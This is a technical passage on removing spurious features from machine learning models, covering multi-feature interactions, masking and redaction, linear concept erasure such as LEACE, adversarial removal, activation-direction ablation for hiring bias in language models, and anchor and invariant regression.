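Removing one spurious feature can make a model depend more on another. Khani and Liang extend their linear model to several spurious features, each with its own true weights βⁱ. Proposition 3 gives the weight that the minimum-norm solution puts on feature i:

wᵢ = (θ*·Πβⁱ − Σ wⱼ βⁱ·Πβʲ) / (1 + βⁱ·Πβⁱ),

where the sum runs over the other spurious features. If two spurious features carry similar information in the training data, they share the work of fitting it. When developers remove one, the other takes over its share.

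In Khani and Liang's example, θ* = [2, 2, 2], β¹ = [1, −3, 0] and β² = [1, 0, −3]. The only training example is [1, 0, 0], with an answer of 2 and both spurious features, s₁ and s₂, equal to 1. A model with both features gives each a weight of 2/3. Removing s₂ raises the weight on s₁ to 1, so the same change to s₁ moves the prediction 1.5 times as far.

When we substitute for the spurious features as before, the model that uses both becomes [2, −2, −2] and the model that uses only s₁ becomes [2, −3, 0]. The correct answer is 2 for both of the inputs [0, 1, 0] and [0, 0, 1]. Removing s₂ raises the squared error from 16 to 25 on the first input but lowers it from 16 to 4 on the second. Removing both features leaves [2, 0, 0], which has a squared error of 4 on each input.

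The Stanford AI Lab post states without qualification that removing one spurious feature makes the model more sensitive to the other, but the formula allows the opposite. Suppose the training inputs are [1, 0] and [0, 1], the answer is the first coordinate, s₁ is the sum of the two coordinates, and s₂ is the first minus twice the second. Removing s₂ then lowers the weight on s₁ from 7/17 to 1/3. Whether the weight rises or falls depends on how the spurious features relate to each other and to the answer in the training data.

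On CelebA the effect was small. Khani and Liang trained one model with both hair colour and earrings as spurious features, and another with earrings alone. (Their table labels the earrings "necklace", but the text and the matching figures elsewhere in the paper show that they meant earrings.) The gap between accuracy and robust accuracy was 15.4 points with hair colour (83.9% and 68.5%) and 16.8 points without it. Accuracy for people with earrings and no lipstick fell from 37.0% to 33.3% when hair colour was removed.

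In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) found much larger effects in photographs. In their UrbanCars dataset, a model has to tell city cars from country cars. The background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the type of car 95% of the time. The table shows results for ordinary training and for group DRO, which concentrates training on the worst-performing groups.

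| Training | Accuracy on data like the training data | Drop when only the background misleads | Drop when only the object misleads | Drop when both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 15.3 points | 11.2 points | 69.2 points |
| Corrected for background | 96.0% | 4.2 points | 26.9 points | 56.5 points |
| Corrected for object | 95.7% | 31.4 points | 0.5 points | 54.9 points |
| Corrected for both | 91.6% | 10.9 points | 3.6 points | 16.4 points |

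Correcting for one feature more than doubled the drop caused by the other. Correcting for both reduced every drop but lowered accuracy on familiar data by 6 points. These methods change how much each training example counts and leave the features in the input, so the figures don't measure the effect of removing a feature.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains how this can happen even with unlimited data. In Alavi's linear model, the features are independent given the answer, and a feature that matches the answer with probability p counts for ln(p/(1 − p)). If a core feature matches 90% of the time, spurious feature A 95% and spurious feature B 80%, they count for 2.20, 2.94 and 1.39 respectively.

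When only A misleads, the core feature and B together count for 3.59, which exceeds A's 2.94, so the prediction is right. If developers delete B, or neutralise it by training on copies in which it takes random values, only the core feature's 2.20 counts against A, and the prediction becomes wrong. The weight on A hasn't changed, unlike in Khani and Liang's example. The prediction changes because the model no longer uses B, which can also mislead but in this case pointed to the right answer.

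Neutralising A instead would make the prediction right whenever the core feature is right, because 2.20 exceeds 1.39. More generally, developers can leave some spurious features in place if the core feature outweighs the remaining ones combined. Alavi also proves that neutralising more features never lowers worst-group accuracy, even when it lowers accuracy in other groups. In the UrbanCars table, either correction likewise shrinks the drop that occurs when both features mislead.

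Alavi's experiments with deep networks mostly agree. On photographs of birds with a misleading background and a misleading watermark, neutralising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. It raised accuracy in the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%, and neutralising both features raised it to 98.2%.

Correcting for one feature can help with another. In *Out of Spuriousity* (2024), methods that corrected for gender in CelebA also improved accuracy for groups defined by other attributes, because attributes such as gender and beards are strongly correlated. In UrbanCars, by contrast, the background and the object are independent within each type of car.

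### An order of checks

The swap test comes first because it takes little effort and a failure is conclusive. Developers should measure the change in the model's score as well as the number of changed labels. When Alavi gave a network eight redundant spurious features, changing one rarely changed the label, because the other seven still supported it. Counting changed labels detected none of the features in three of five training runs, while measuring the change in score detected all eight.

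If software generates the swaps, a person should inspect a sample of them for two faults. The edit may alter the object as well as the background, which can change the correct answer. It may also leave the background unchanged, which makes any model look stable. The second fault was more common in Alavi's experiments with generated edits, where only 14 to 43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background.

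The next check is to train a separate model to predict s from the remaining inputs. Developers need to keep a record of s for this test, even though the deployed model never receives it. If the separate model does no better than guessing, the remaining inputs probably contain no strong stand-in for s, although a more powerful model might still find one.

Success at predicting s shows only that a stand-in for s is available, not that the model uses it. In the three-feature example, z predicts s perfectly, but the core model and the self-trained model use z differently. To check whether a model uses a stand-in, developers can compare its predictions on examples that have the same correct answer but different values of s. In the example with t, when the correct answer is 1, the model that keeps t predicts 1 for 90% of examples with s = 1 and 10% of those with s = 0. The model that uses only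 z predicts 1 for 80% of both. A difference can also come from a core feature that happens to correlate with s, so developers who find one need to test further.

That test uses data in which s and its stand-ins differ. Where t differs from s, the model that keeps t is right only 5% of the time. If t were a real reason for the answer, it would still help predict the answer in those cases. Such examples are often rare in ordinary data, so developers may have to collect them from another source or construct them, for instance by editing the earrings out of a photograph. Examples in which s points to the wrong answer are also useful, as with the pairs of differing digits in Double-MNIST, which revealed what robust accuracy had missed.

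Last, developers should check for other spurious features by repeating the tests for each feature they suspect, before and after removing s, and reporting accuracy for every combination of misleading features. Worst-group accuracy alone isn't enough, since it can improve while accuracy on other groups gets worse. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) points out that a group may do badly because of one misleading cue, several, or a lack of evidence for the right answer.

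Automatic searches can stop too early. Li and colleagues found that a network trained on UrbanCars relied mostly on the background after one pass through the data and more on the object after the second. Methods that inspect the network at one moment therefore tend to find only one of the two. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a measure of how easily a network learns each feature has the same weakness, because it misses a spurious feature that the network learns later than another.

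Searching ordinary data cannot rule out every remaining spurious feature, because two causal explanations can fit the same data but imply that different features will stay reliable. Alavi bounds a model's error after edits such as swapped backgrounds, with a correction for faulty edits. This bound covers only the kinds of edit that the developers tried, one at a time.

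## Removing a feature that is not a separate input

The proof that a core model ignores s starts by replacing s with a placeholder. A developer can do this when s is a column in a table or a word on a list. But the background of a photograph is not a separate input, and the clues to a writer's race may be spread across a cover letter. To remove such a feature, the developer needs a removal step R, which takes the whole input x and returns a cleaned version R(x). The model then predicts from R(x).

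The predictions are certain to ignore s only if R returns the same cleaned version whatever the value of s. A rule such as "delete column 7" always does this, and a reviewer can confirm it by reading the code. A program that separates objects from backgrounds learned to do so from examples, so it works on some photographs and fails on others. Let p be the share of inputs on which R fails. If the loss is always 0 or 1, then

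Error ≤ Robust error ≤ Error + p.

Where R succeeds, changing s has no effect, so the worst loss equals the ordinary loss. Where R fails, the worst loss is at most 1 higher.

When s is a separate input, p is zero for every data distribution, and Khani and Liang's claim about removal applies. Otherwise, p depends on the data distribution. Suppose the program leaves traces of the background in 3% of daytime photographs and 20% of night photographs. If 10% of the photographs were taken at night, p is 4.7%. If 60% were, p is 13.2%, even with the same program and model.

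### Masks, crops and redactions

Even a program that finds the background perfectly has to replace it with something, often black pixels. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) examined how black pixels affect a trained model. They blacked out square patches of photographs and ran ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the results. It labelled a flatworm a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. When they blacked out a random half of every image in a large test set, the predictions clustered in a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton.

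The model had never seen masked images in training. Jain and colleagues retrained it on images with half of the patches blacked out at random, and its predictions changed much less often when they masked parts of an image. A core model gets the same benefit because it trains on masked inputs from the start. The benefit holds as long as the masks resemble the ones used in training.

Retraining doesn't help when the mask carries information. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, warns that marking a feature as missing can add information to the input. For example, metal tokens in chest X-rays identify the hospital. If software finds each token and paints a black square over it, the square's position can identify the hospital as well as the token did, and a model trained on these images can learn to use the square.

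The developer can avoid this by blacking out the same corner of every X-ray, whether or not that corner contains a token. This mask doesn't depend on the image, so the proof for separate inputs applies to every pixel under it. The guarantee covers only that corner, so a token that a hospital places elsewhere can still affect the model's output.

Text is harder to mask by position, so developers may ask a language model to redact it. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) describes a system that rewrites users' questions to remove details of their identity before another model answers them. The system has to keep the details that matter to the answer, such as a patient's age in a question about a dose. The rewritten questions agreed with human judgments 98.8% of the time. That figure estimates how reliable the removal step is on the test questions,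 and a developer would have to measure it again for other users or languages.

### Words that the answer depends on

Removing some misleading features makes the question unanswerable. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, use two probabilities to distinguish these features from irrelevant ones. The probability of necessity is the chance that changing the feature would change the correct answer. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different answer would produce the original answer.

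A director's name in a film review scores low on both. Replacing "Spielberg" with another name doesn't make a positive review negative. The word "not", however, can be needed to get the answer right. Suppose a model has to decide whether "The differential will not grow" contradicts "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time". It does, but nobody can tell with "not" masked. The word is also misleading, because the people who wrote the training examples often created contradictions by adding a negation, so a model can learn to answer "contradiction" whenever a negation appears.

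The swap test gives the wrong result for a word like "not", since a good model should change its answer when the word is removed. Developers can instead collect examples that share the feature but have different correct answers, though the result then depends on how they build the examples. Joshi and colleagues studied a related tendency of models to predict that one sentence follows from another if the two share most of their words. On sentence pairs where this prediction is wrong, the language model RoBERTa-large was right 93.6% of the time on one test set and 56.2% on another. The harder set contains constructions that were rare in training, such as certain passives, so the low score reflects unfamiliar grammar as well as reliance on shared words.

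Joshi and colleagues also tried to remove features from the model's internal representation, the list of numbers that a network computes from an input and uses for its prediction. Their method repeatedly finds a direction from which a linear classifier can read the feature and deletes that direction. Removing the feature barely affected accuracy on the task when it was a pair of exclamation marks that they had deliberately tied to one answer. When they removed word overlap, accuracy on the hardest group of examples fell sharply at about the point where the classifier could no longer read the overlap. The model needed information about shared words to compare the two sentences.

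### Averaging a feature out of a fixed model

Developers who can't retrain a model sometimes remove a feature by averaging the predictions over its possible values. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, analyse this for tools that explain predictions. In the notation used here, the averaged model is

M̄(z) = Σ q(s) M(z, s),

where the sum runs over the values of s and q gives each value's weight. There are three common choices of q. It can put all its weight on one baseline value, follow the overall frequencies of s in the data, or follow the frequencies of s among inputs with the same z.

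The choice can reverse the predictions. One example is the linear classifier from the section on proofs, which predicts the sign of z + 2s, where z and s are each +1 or −1.

| Values used for s | Averaged score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline of 0 | z | Same as z |
| Overall frequencies, with s = +1 in 90% of the data | z + 1.6 | Always +1 |
| Frequencies given z, where s equals z 80% of the time | 2.2z | Same as z |
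| Frequencies given z, where s equals z 10% of the time | −0.6z | Opposite of z |

Once q is fixed, all these models pass the swap test on any data, because s no longer enters the calculation. Their predictions still depend on the data q came from. In the last two rows, the averaging estimates s from z and then predicts from that estimate, so z acts as a proxy for s.

Lin and colleagues show that this choice also affects stability. Suppose the model's output never exceeds B in size and changes by at most L for each unit of change in its input. Averaging over a baseline or over the overall frequencies preserves the limit L. Averaging over the frequencies given z allows an additional change of up to 2B times the distance between the distributions of s at the old and new values of z. A tiny change in z can therefore change the prediction a lot if it changes the distribution of s given z.

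The other two choices have the opposite weakness. They can pair z with values of s that never occur with it, and the model's output on such pairs may be as arbitrary as ResNet-50's on black patches. For backgrounds, any form of averaging also needs a program to separate the object and produce replacement scenes, and the program's errors add to those of the average.

### Training against an adversary

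Instead of changing the input, developers can try to make a network's internal representation uninformative about s. In adversarial removal, they train three parts together. An encoder turns the input into a representation h, a classifier predicts the answer from h, and an adversary tries to predict s from h. The adversary minimises its own loss, while the encoder minimises

loss of the classifier − loss of the adversary.

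The encoder is trained to help the classifier and to make the adversary fail. Even if the adversary does no better than guessing, the encoder may not have removed s.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested that conclusion on tweets. One experiment's task was to predict whether a tweet had contained a positive or a negative emoji, and the feature to remove was the author's race, inferred from location and dialect. Both races were equally common, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary predicted race with 49.0% accuracy. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new attacker with the same architecture on the same data. It predicted race with 56.0% accuracy.

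On 166,000 tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training, the attacker did better still, at 59.7%. The encoder had hidden race more thoroughly in the tweets it was trained on than in new ones. Other tasks and attributes showed the same leakage:

| Task | Feature to remove | Attacker's accuracy without removal | Attacker's accuracy after removal | Task accuracy without and with removal |
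|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Whether the tweet mentions a user | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Whether the tweet mentions a user | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Whether the tweet mentions a user | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

The adversary's failure to recover the feature doesn't rule out success by another classifier, especially since the adversary was trained against an encoder that kept changing. Larger adversaries and groups of adversaries reduced the leakage, but no variant removed the information completely.

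### Erasure by formula

Another method uses a calculation instead of a contest. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves exactly when a representation hides a feature s from every linear classifier. It calls the feature linearly guarded if, for any convex loss, no linear predictor of s has a lower average loss than the best constant guess. Convex losses include the usual ones for training classifiers.

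No linear predictor of s from h beats the best constant guess exactly when the average of h is the same in every group of examples that share a value of s. One direction follows from convexity. With a convex loss, a group's average loss is at least the loss at its average prediction, and a linear predictor's average prediction for a group is its prediction at the group's average h. If all groups have the same average h, that prediction is the same for all of them, so guessing it for every example does at least as well as the predictor.

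LEACE, the resulting method, makes the averages equal while changing h as little as possible, measured by the average squared distance. When s has two values and no entry of h duplicates the others, its formula reduces to

r(h) = h − k(h) c, with k(h) = [c·Σ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [c·Σ⁻¹c].

Here μ is the average of h, Σ is the covariance matrix of h, and c lists the covariance of each entry of h with s. The method therefore removes a single direction. The developer has to estimate μ, Σ and c from a sample of inputs with known values of s.

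The guarantee is exact on the sample that produced the eraser, but He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that it does not automatically extend to unseen data. They also warn about the common check of training a linear classifier to find s in the erased representations. On the same sample, a fully trained classifier must end up with a constant guess, so the result confirms that the eraser was computed correctly but does not show whether it works on new inputs.

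### An eraser that fails on new data

Let h have two entries. In the fitting data, s is +1 or −1 equally often, h₁ equals s, and h₂ is random noise from a standard normal distribution. Only h₁ varies with s, so c = (1, 0). Both averages are 0 and Σ is the identity matrix, which gives k(h) = h₁ and

r(h) = (0, h₂).

The eraser deletes h₁. On these data, that leaves only noise, from which no classifier can recover s.

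In use, h₂ equals s plus standard normal noise. This could happen if only names indicated race in the résumés used for fitting, while in later résumés colleges do too. The eraser still deletes h₁ and leaves h₂ unchanged. If s is +1, h₂ is positive whenever the noise exceeds −1, which happens 84% of the time. By symmetry, h₂ is negative equally often when s is −1, so its sign recovers s 84% of the time. The predictions of any later layer that uses h₂ now vary with s.

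A developer with labelled examples of the new data can fit the eraser again. If h₁ still equals s, both entries have a covariance of 1 with s. The variance of h₂ is now 2 and its covariance with h₁ is 1. The formula again gives k(h) = h₁, but c is now (1, 1), so

r(h) = (0, h₂ − h₁).

The difference h₂ − h₁ is just the noise, and the erasure is perfect again. But the developer has to notice that the data have changed, and has to know the value of s for each new example in order to calculate c.

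### What linear erasure leaves behind

Even on the fitting data, equal averages may hide a feature only from linear classifiers. Suppose h is a single number that is always 0 when s is −1, and is 1 or −1 equally often when s is +1. Both groups average 0, so LEACE changes nothing, but squaring h reveals s every time. The later layers of a neural network are nonlinear and can do the equivalent. According to *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), hiding a feature from nonlinear classifiers as well is largely an open problem.

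A linear classifier can also find s among inputs with the same correct answer y. He and colleagues prove that if s and y are associated, a representation can hide s from linear classifiers both across all inputs and among inputs with the same y only if it loses all linear information about y.

The conflict appears in the earlier example, where the correct answer is "yes" for 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 2. Suppose a linear score averages t higher for "yes" cases than for "no" cases. If the groups had the same average score within each answer, group 1 would average 0.6t higher overall because it has more "yes" cases. To make the overall averages equal, the eraser must lower group 1's scores by 0.6t relative to group 2's within each answer. Anyone who knows the correct answers can use that difference to infer the group.

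He and colleagues found such leakage in practice. They applied LEACE to the representations of four image models, for 85 pairs of attributes in CelebA, and in every model some information about the erased attribute remained among images with the same answer. They also tried to hide the presence of a chest tube in representations of chest X-rays meant for diagnosing a collapsed lung. A tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though an attacker using the erased representations did worse than one who knew only the diagnosis.

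Their alternative equalises the averages within each answer and leaves in the some information about s that the answer itself gives. On the X-rays, it recovered most of the accuracy that a linear classifier had lost with LEACE, without increasing the leakage within answers by more than a small margin set in advance. The developer needs the correct answers as well as s to fit it, and its guarantee also covers only the fitting data.

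### Directions inside language models

A large language model computes a list of numbers, called an activation, at every layer for every piece of text, so there is no single representation to remove a feature from. Researchers often treat a concept as a direction in these activations, estimate the direction from examples and delete it. According to *MidSteer* (2026), this deletion is the same as LEACE in the special case where the numbers in an activation each average zero, have the same variance and are uncorrelated with each other.

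Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used the approach to reduce bias in hiring. They took the directions for race and gender from short synthetic scenarios in which names or pronouns signalled the person's group. At each layer, they subtracted one group's average activation from the other's and rescaled the result to get a direction u of length 1. They then changed every activation v to

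v′ = v − (v·u − b)u,

where b is the midpoint between the two groups along u. With a single direction, v′·u equals b for every input whatsoever. That part of the method is distribution-independent. Whether u captures everything the model uses to represent race is an empirical question.

The tests used different data, 111 real résumés from information technology. The prompts told the models not to discriminate, and with simple prompts the differences in interview rates were small. But when the researchers added a description of a company's culture from its careers page to the prompt, the gap for one open model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2% to 11% in favour of Black candidates. With the directions neutralised, the gaps in all four open models were typically below 1% and always below 2.5%.

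The directions also worked on a cue that the synthetic scenarios didn't contain. Karvonen and Marks replaced the names with membership of an alumni group, from either a historically Black institution such as Howard University or a mostly white one such as Georgetown. The models favoured candidates from the Black institutions, and the directions estimated from names reduced this bias too. The eraser in the worked example failed on a new cue because the cue appeared in a different entry of h, whereas these models seem to represent names and colleges in overlapping ways.

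Removing the feature lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. The replacement value also matters, as it does with black patches. In early trials, setting the component along u to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, got less encouraging results from smaller models. They searched all the layers of Gemma 2B for the set of directions that best reproduced the effect of changing an applicant's name, and chose 500 dimensions. At a single layer, they replaced each applicant's values in those dimensions with the average over all races. They fitted the directions on college admissions prompts written as ordinary sentences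 and tested them elsewhere. The bias score in the table measures how much decisions differ between four races for equally qualified applicants, from 0 (no difference) to 50.

| Test prompts | Bias score before | Bias score after | Acceptance rate before | Acceptance rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, same format | 13.5 | 5.8 | 55% | 60% |
| Hiring | 7.3 | 2.7 | 66% | 70% |
| Admissions, profile as a bulleted list | 9.5 | 3.1 | 41% | 4% |
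| Admissions, race stated outright | 22.3 | 4.8 | 54% | 74% |

The method also worked for hiring. With a bulleted list, the bias score fell mainly because the model rejected nearly everyone. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, the score fell substantially, but replacing the model's entire activation with an average over applicants lowered it almost as much, so the race directions account for little of the drop. A developer who reported only the bias scores would have called all four tests successful.

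The two studies differ in model size, in how they found the directions and in how many layers they changed, so it is unclear which difference explains the results. Both tested only a few formats. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) states the usual assumption behind fitting on one dataset and using the result on another, which is that the inputs may differ but their relationship to the concept must be the same. *Fairness Pruning* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that state a demographic attribute to locate individual neurons that respond to it, but does not establish whether the same neurons respond when the attribute is only implied.

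### Choosing the components by hand

The researchers in these studies knew which feature to remove and had examples labelled with it. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) presents a method that needs neither. The method uses a sparse autoencoder to break activations down into many components, which people can often interpret. A person inspects the ones that most affect a classifier's answers and switches off those that look irrelevant to the task.

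The researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier couldn't learn from the data whether to use profession or gender. The researchers found 67 components that contributed to its answers and judged 55 irrelevant, some because they promoted words associated with women. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

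| Classifier | Answers that match profession | Answers that match gender | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 components switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Switched off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

An answer unrelated to gender would match gender 50% of the time, so the edit removed nearly all of the dependence. The retrained classifier was about as accurate as one trained on balanced data. The test completely removed the link between gender and profession, which is a severe shift. But the biographies came from the same collection, and the model, Pythia-70M, is tiny by current standards. The edit also can't remove anything that the autoencoder failed to capture.

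Labelled data can produce the wrong direction altogether. In *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026) looked for the direction that represents whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. In 95% of their training examples, singular subjects came in simple phrases and plural ones in phrases with a relative clause. They followed the common practice of subtracting the average activation for singular subjects from the average for plural ones.

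The resulting direction classified 93.3% of similar examples correctly. It was right 50.0% of the time when phrase type and number were unrelated, and 6.0% of the time when the researchers reversed the link. They got the same three figures in all four settings, which covered three language models. A direction that measured only the type of phrase would score 95%, 50% and 5%. Deleting the researchers' direction to remove grammatical number would therefore mostly remove information about relative clauses. Karvonen and Marks reduced this risk by using scenarios designed to vary the person's group while keeping the rest of the text the same.

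Before removing a feature, a developer should check that the model uses it. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports experiments in which language models predicted the opinions of demographic groups. Replacing the whole demographic identity in the prompt moved the predictions of Mistral-7B-Instruct by only 3.9% of their total error. This result gives a rough ceiling on how much editing the identity inside the model could change the predictions. If the ceiling is low, a successful erasure will change almost nothing, even if a classifier could easily detect the identity beforehand.

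### Invariance by construction and invariance from examples

Some models are insensitive to a change because of how they calculate, whatever they learned. Suppose a developer wants an image classifier to ignore whether a photograph is mirrored. The system can run the model on the photograph and on its mirror image and average the two scores:

M̄(x) = ½[M(x) + M(mirror of x)].

Mirroring x swaps the two terms and leaves the total the same. This is true for every image and every M, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the data, just as it doesn't for a separate input. Training M on mirrored copies instead would make its answers for an image and its mirror image similar on photographs like those in the training set, with no guarantee for others.

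Vision transformers allow a form of removal by construction because they process an image as separate patches. The developer can leave some patches out instead of painting them black, so the content of those patches can't affect the prediction. Jain and colleagues compared this with masking by using LIME, which ranks the regions of an image by how hiding them changes the prediction. With ResNet-50, the top-ranked regions for different mask colours agreed little more than random rankings would. Leaving patches out involves no mask colour, so the rankings can't vary with it.

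The guarantee covers the content of the omitted patches. The model still receives the positions of the remaining patches, so it can detect the shape of the gap. Someone also has to decide which patches belong to the background, and many contain part of the object too. Invariance to mirroring is easy to build into a model because software can mirror an image exactly. There is no exact operation for replacing the background of an arbitrary photograph without changing anything else, so developers have to use examples to teach a model to ignore backgrounds.

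Several training methods aim for this kind of learned invariance by dividing the data into environments, such as simple phrases and phrases with relative clauses, and penalising a model that works differently in each. V-REx penalises variation in the loss between environments, and IRM requires the same classifier to be optimal in all of them. Group DRO, the method from the UrbanCars experiments, treats each environment as a group.

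Karlekar and colleagues tested all three methods on singular and plural subjects. Accuracy was between 90% and 94% on data like the training data. It fell to between 8% and 42% when the link between phrase type and grammatical number was reversed, even though the methods had access to the type of every training phrase.

A likely reason is that the penalties had little to detect. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, a classifier that uses only the type of phrase misclassifies 5% of both simple and complex phrases. Its loss is the same in both environments, and no other classifier that uses only the type of phrase does better in either. All three methods can therefore accept it, although it has learned nothing about grammatical number.

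Karlekar and colleagues propose a method that splits each direction into a part shared by all environments and a part specific to each one. The shared part alone was right 68% to 85% of the time on the reversed data. That is far better than the other methods, but still 15 to 26 points below its accuracy on familiar data.

Learned invariance held up better under a milder change, when the test data contained the same groups as the training data but in different proportions. In a toxicity task, 65% of the training statements concerned LGBTQ people and 5% concerned each of seven other groups. In each test set, a different one of those seven groups was the most common. With the language model Ministral-3B, the accuracy of IRM, V-REx and group DRO fell on average from around 80% to 75%.

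## Choosing between removal, partial protection and perturbation training

Removing the feature s makes sense if s could change in any way at all. Often a developer knows more about how s can change, for example that it has varied between hospitals or seasons only within certain limits. It may then be better to keep s and reduce its weight by an amount that depends on how far it can shift.

### A shift of known size

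Suppose y is the level of a substance in a patient's blood, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. One test gives z, which equals y plus noise with variance 1. A second test gives s, which equals y plus noise with variance 0.25. The second test is more precise, but its zero point differs between laboratories. In use, this may shift every value of s from a laboratory by a constant δ, and the developer knows only that δ lies between −ε and ε.

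A linear model that predicts az + bs has an average squared error of

(1 − a − b)² + a² + 0.25b² + b²δ².

The worst shift is δ = ε or −ε, which turns the last two terms into b²(0.25 + ε²). A possible shift of ε therefore has the same effect on the worst-case error as extra noise of variance ε² in s. With τ = 1/(0.25 + ε²), the weights with the lowest worst-case error are

a = 1/(2 + τ) and b = τ/(2 + τ),

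and that error is 1/(2 + τ).

| Largest shift the model allows for (ε) | Weight on s | Worst error within that limit | Error with no shift | Error at a shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 4.17 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| No limit (s removed) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

As ε grows, the weight on s approaches 0 and the model approaches the core model, whose error is 0.50 for any shift. Removing s is thus the limiting case of protecting against ever larger changes in it. If changes in s are limited to 3, keeping s lowers the worst error by only 0.03, which hardly justifies the work of ensuring that the limit holds.

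The unprotected model in the first row has an error of 1/6 + (4/9)δ². It does worse than removal once the shift exceeds 0.87, which is less than one standard deviation of y. A model that allows for a shift of ε does better than removal until the actual shift exceeds √(2ε² + 0.75). For ε = 1 this is 1.66, so a developer can underestimate the shift somewhat and still get a lower error than by removing s.

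These comparisons cover only error. If the reason for removing s is that two people who differ only in s should get the same prediction, a model that gives s a weight of 0.05 still fails the swap test. Similarly, spammers won't keep their choice of words within a limit set by the developer.

### Learning from past shifts

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, turn this calculation into a general method. It needs a variable A, the anchor, that records a source of variation in the training data, such as the laboratory. The method splits the model's errors into the part that A predicts, here the average error in each laboratory, and the remainder. It then minimises

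average square of the remainder + γ × average square of the part that A predicts.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove for linear models that this sum equals the worst average squared error over a set of shifts. The shifts go in the same directions as those A caused in the training data and can be up to √γ times as large.

Suppose half the blood tests come from a laboratory with δ = 1 and half from one with δ = −1. The average errors in the two laboratories are −b and b, so the penalty is γb². This is the shift term from the example, with γ in place of ε². Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary regression on the pooled data, with a weight of 0.29 on s, and setting it to 9 gives the weight of 0.05. Ordinary regression on data from several laboratories therefore already protects against shifts as large as those in the data.

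Maximum protection amounts to removing a feature only if the feature has no effect on the answer. In an example by Rothenhäusler and colleagues, the input affects the answer with a true coefficient of 1, and a hidden factor influences both. As the protection strength γ grows, the weight anchor regression gives the input therefore approaches 1 rather than 0. Using the true coefficient gives an error of 5 however far the input shifts. At a shift of 1.8, ordinary regression gives an error of 4.66 and anchor regression with γ = 5 gives 4.28. The true coefficient has a lower error than this anchor regression only for shifts above about 3.5.

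The method can't protect against a kind of shift that never occurred in training. If both laboratories had used the same zero point, the penalty would be zero and a large γ would change nothing. The true coefficient doesn't protect against every kind of shift either. When Rothenhäusler and colleagues shifted the hidden factor instead of the input, the true coefficient had a higher error than ordinary regression and anchor regression at every size of shift.

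### When stable features alone are best

If nobody can limit how s changes, a theorem supports removing it. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) calls a set of features invariant if the distribution of y given those features is the same in every setting. The paper proves that the best predictor using only these features has the lowest possible worst-case error over all distributions that preserve that conditional distribution.

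The proof is short in the linear case. The invariant predictor has the same error in every permitted distribution. In one of these distributions, the remaining features are pure noise, so using them can't reduce the error. Every other predictor therefore has at least as high an error there as the invariant predictor, so its worst-case error is also at least as high.

The relationship between y and the invariant features has to hold in use as well as in training, and the training data can't confirm that it will. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues believe that nothing useful can be said about an unseen setting without such an assumption. In the blood-test example, the assumption fails if the first test also drifts. If both tests could drift without limit, we would remove z too, for the same reason, and the model would predict the average level for every patient, with an error of 1.

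Using only invariant features can also be better on average. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues study a model in which s is a multiple of y plus noise, and the multiple differs between settings. If the multiple varies around zero, the invariant predictor has the lower average error. If it varies around another value, this is true only when the variation is large enough.

Removing a feature can make a model's errors more consistent but larger on average. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, training on one season and testing on the other three. One model used only humidity and wind speed, which a statistical test had identified as stable, and the other also used temperature. The model with temperature had an average error of 51, against 58 for the stable model, but its errors covered a range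 of 105, compared with 35. The statistical test had used data from all four seasons, which a developer facing an unknown setting wouldn't have.

In a simulation, Subbaswamy and colleagues set the strength of the relationship between the unstable feature and the answer to 5 in training and varied it in deployment. The model with all features did better on average than the stable model when the standard deviation of the strength in deployment was below about 3.1, but its worst error was always higher.

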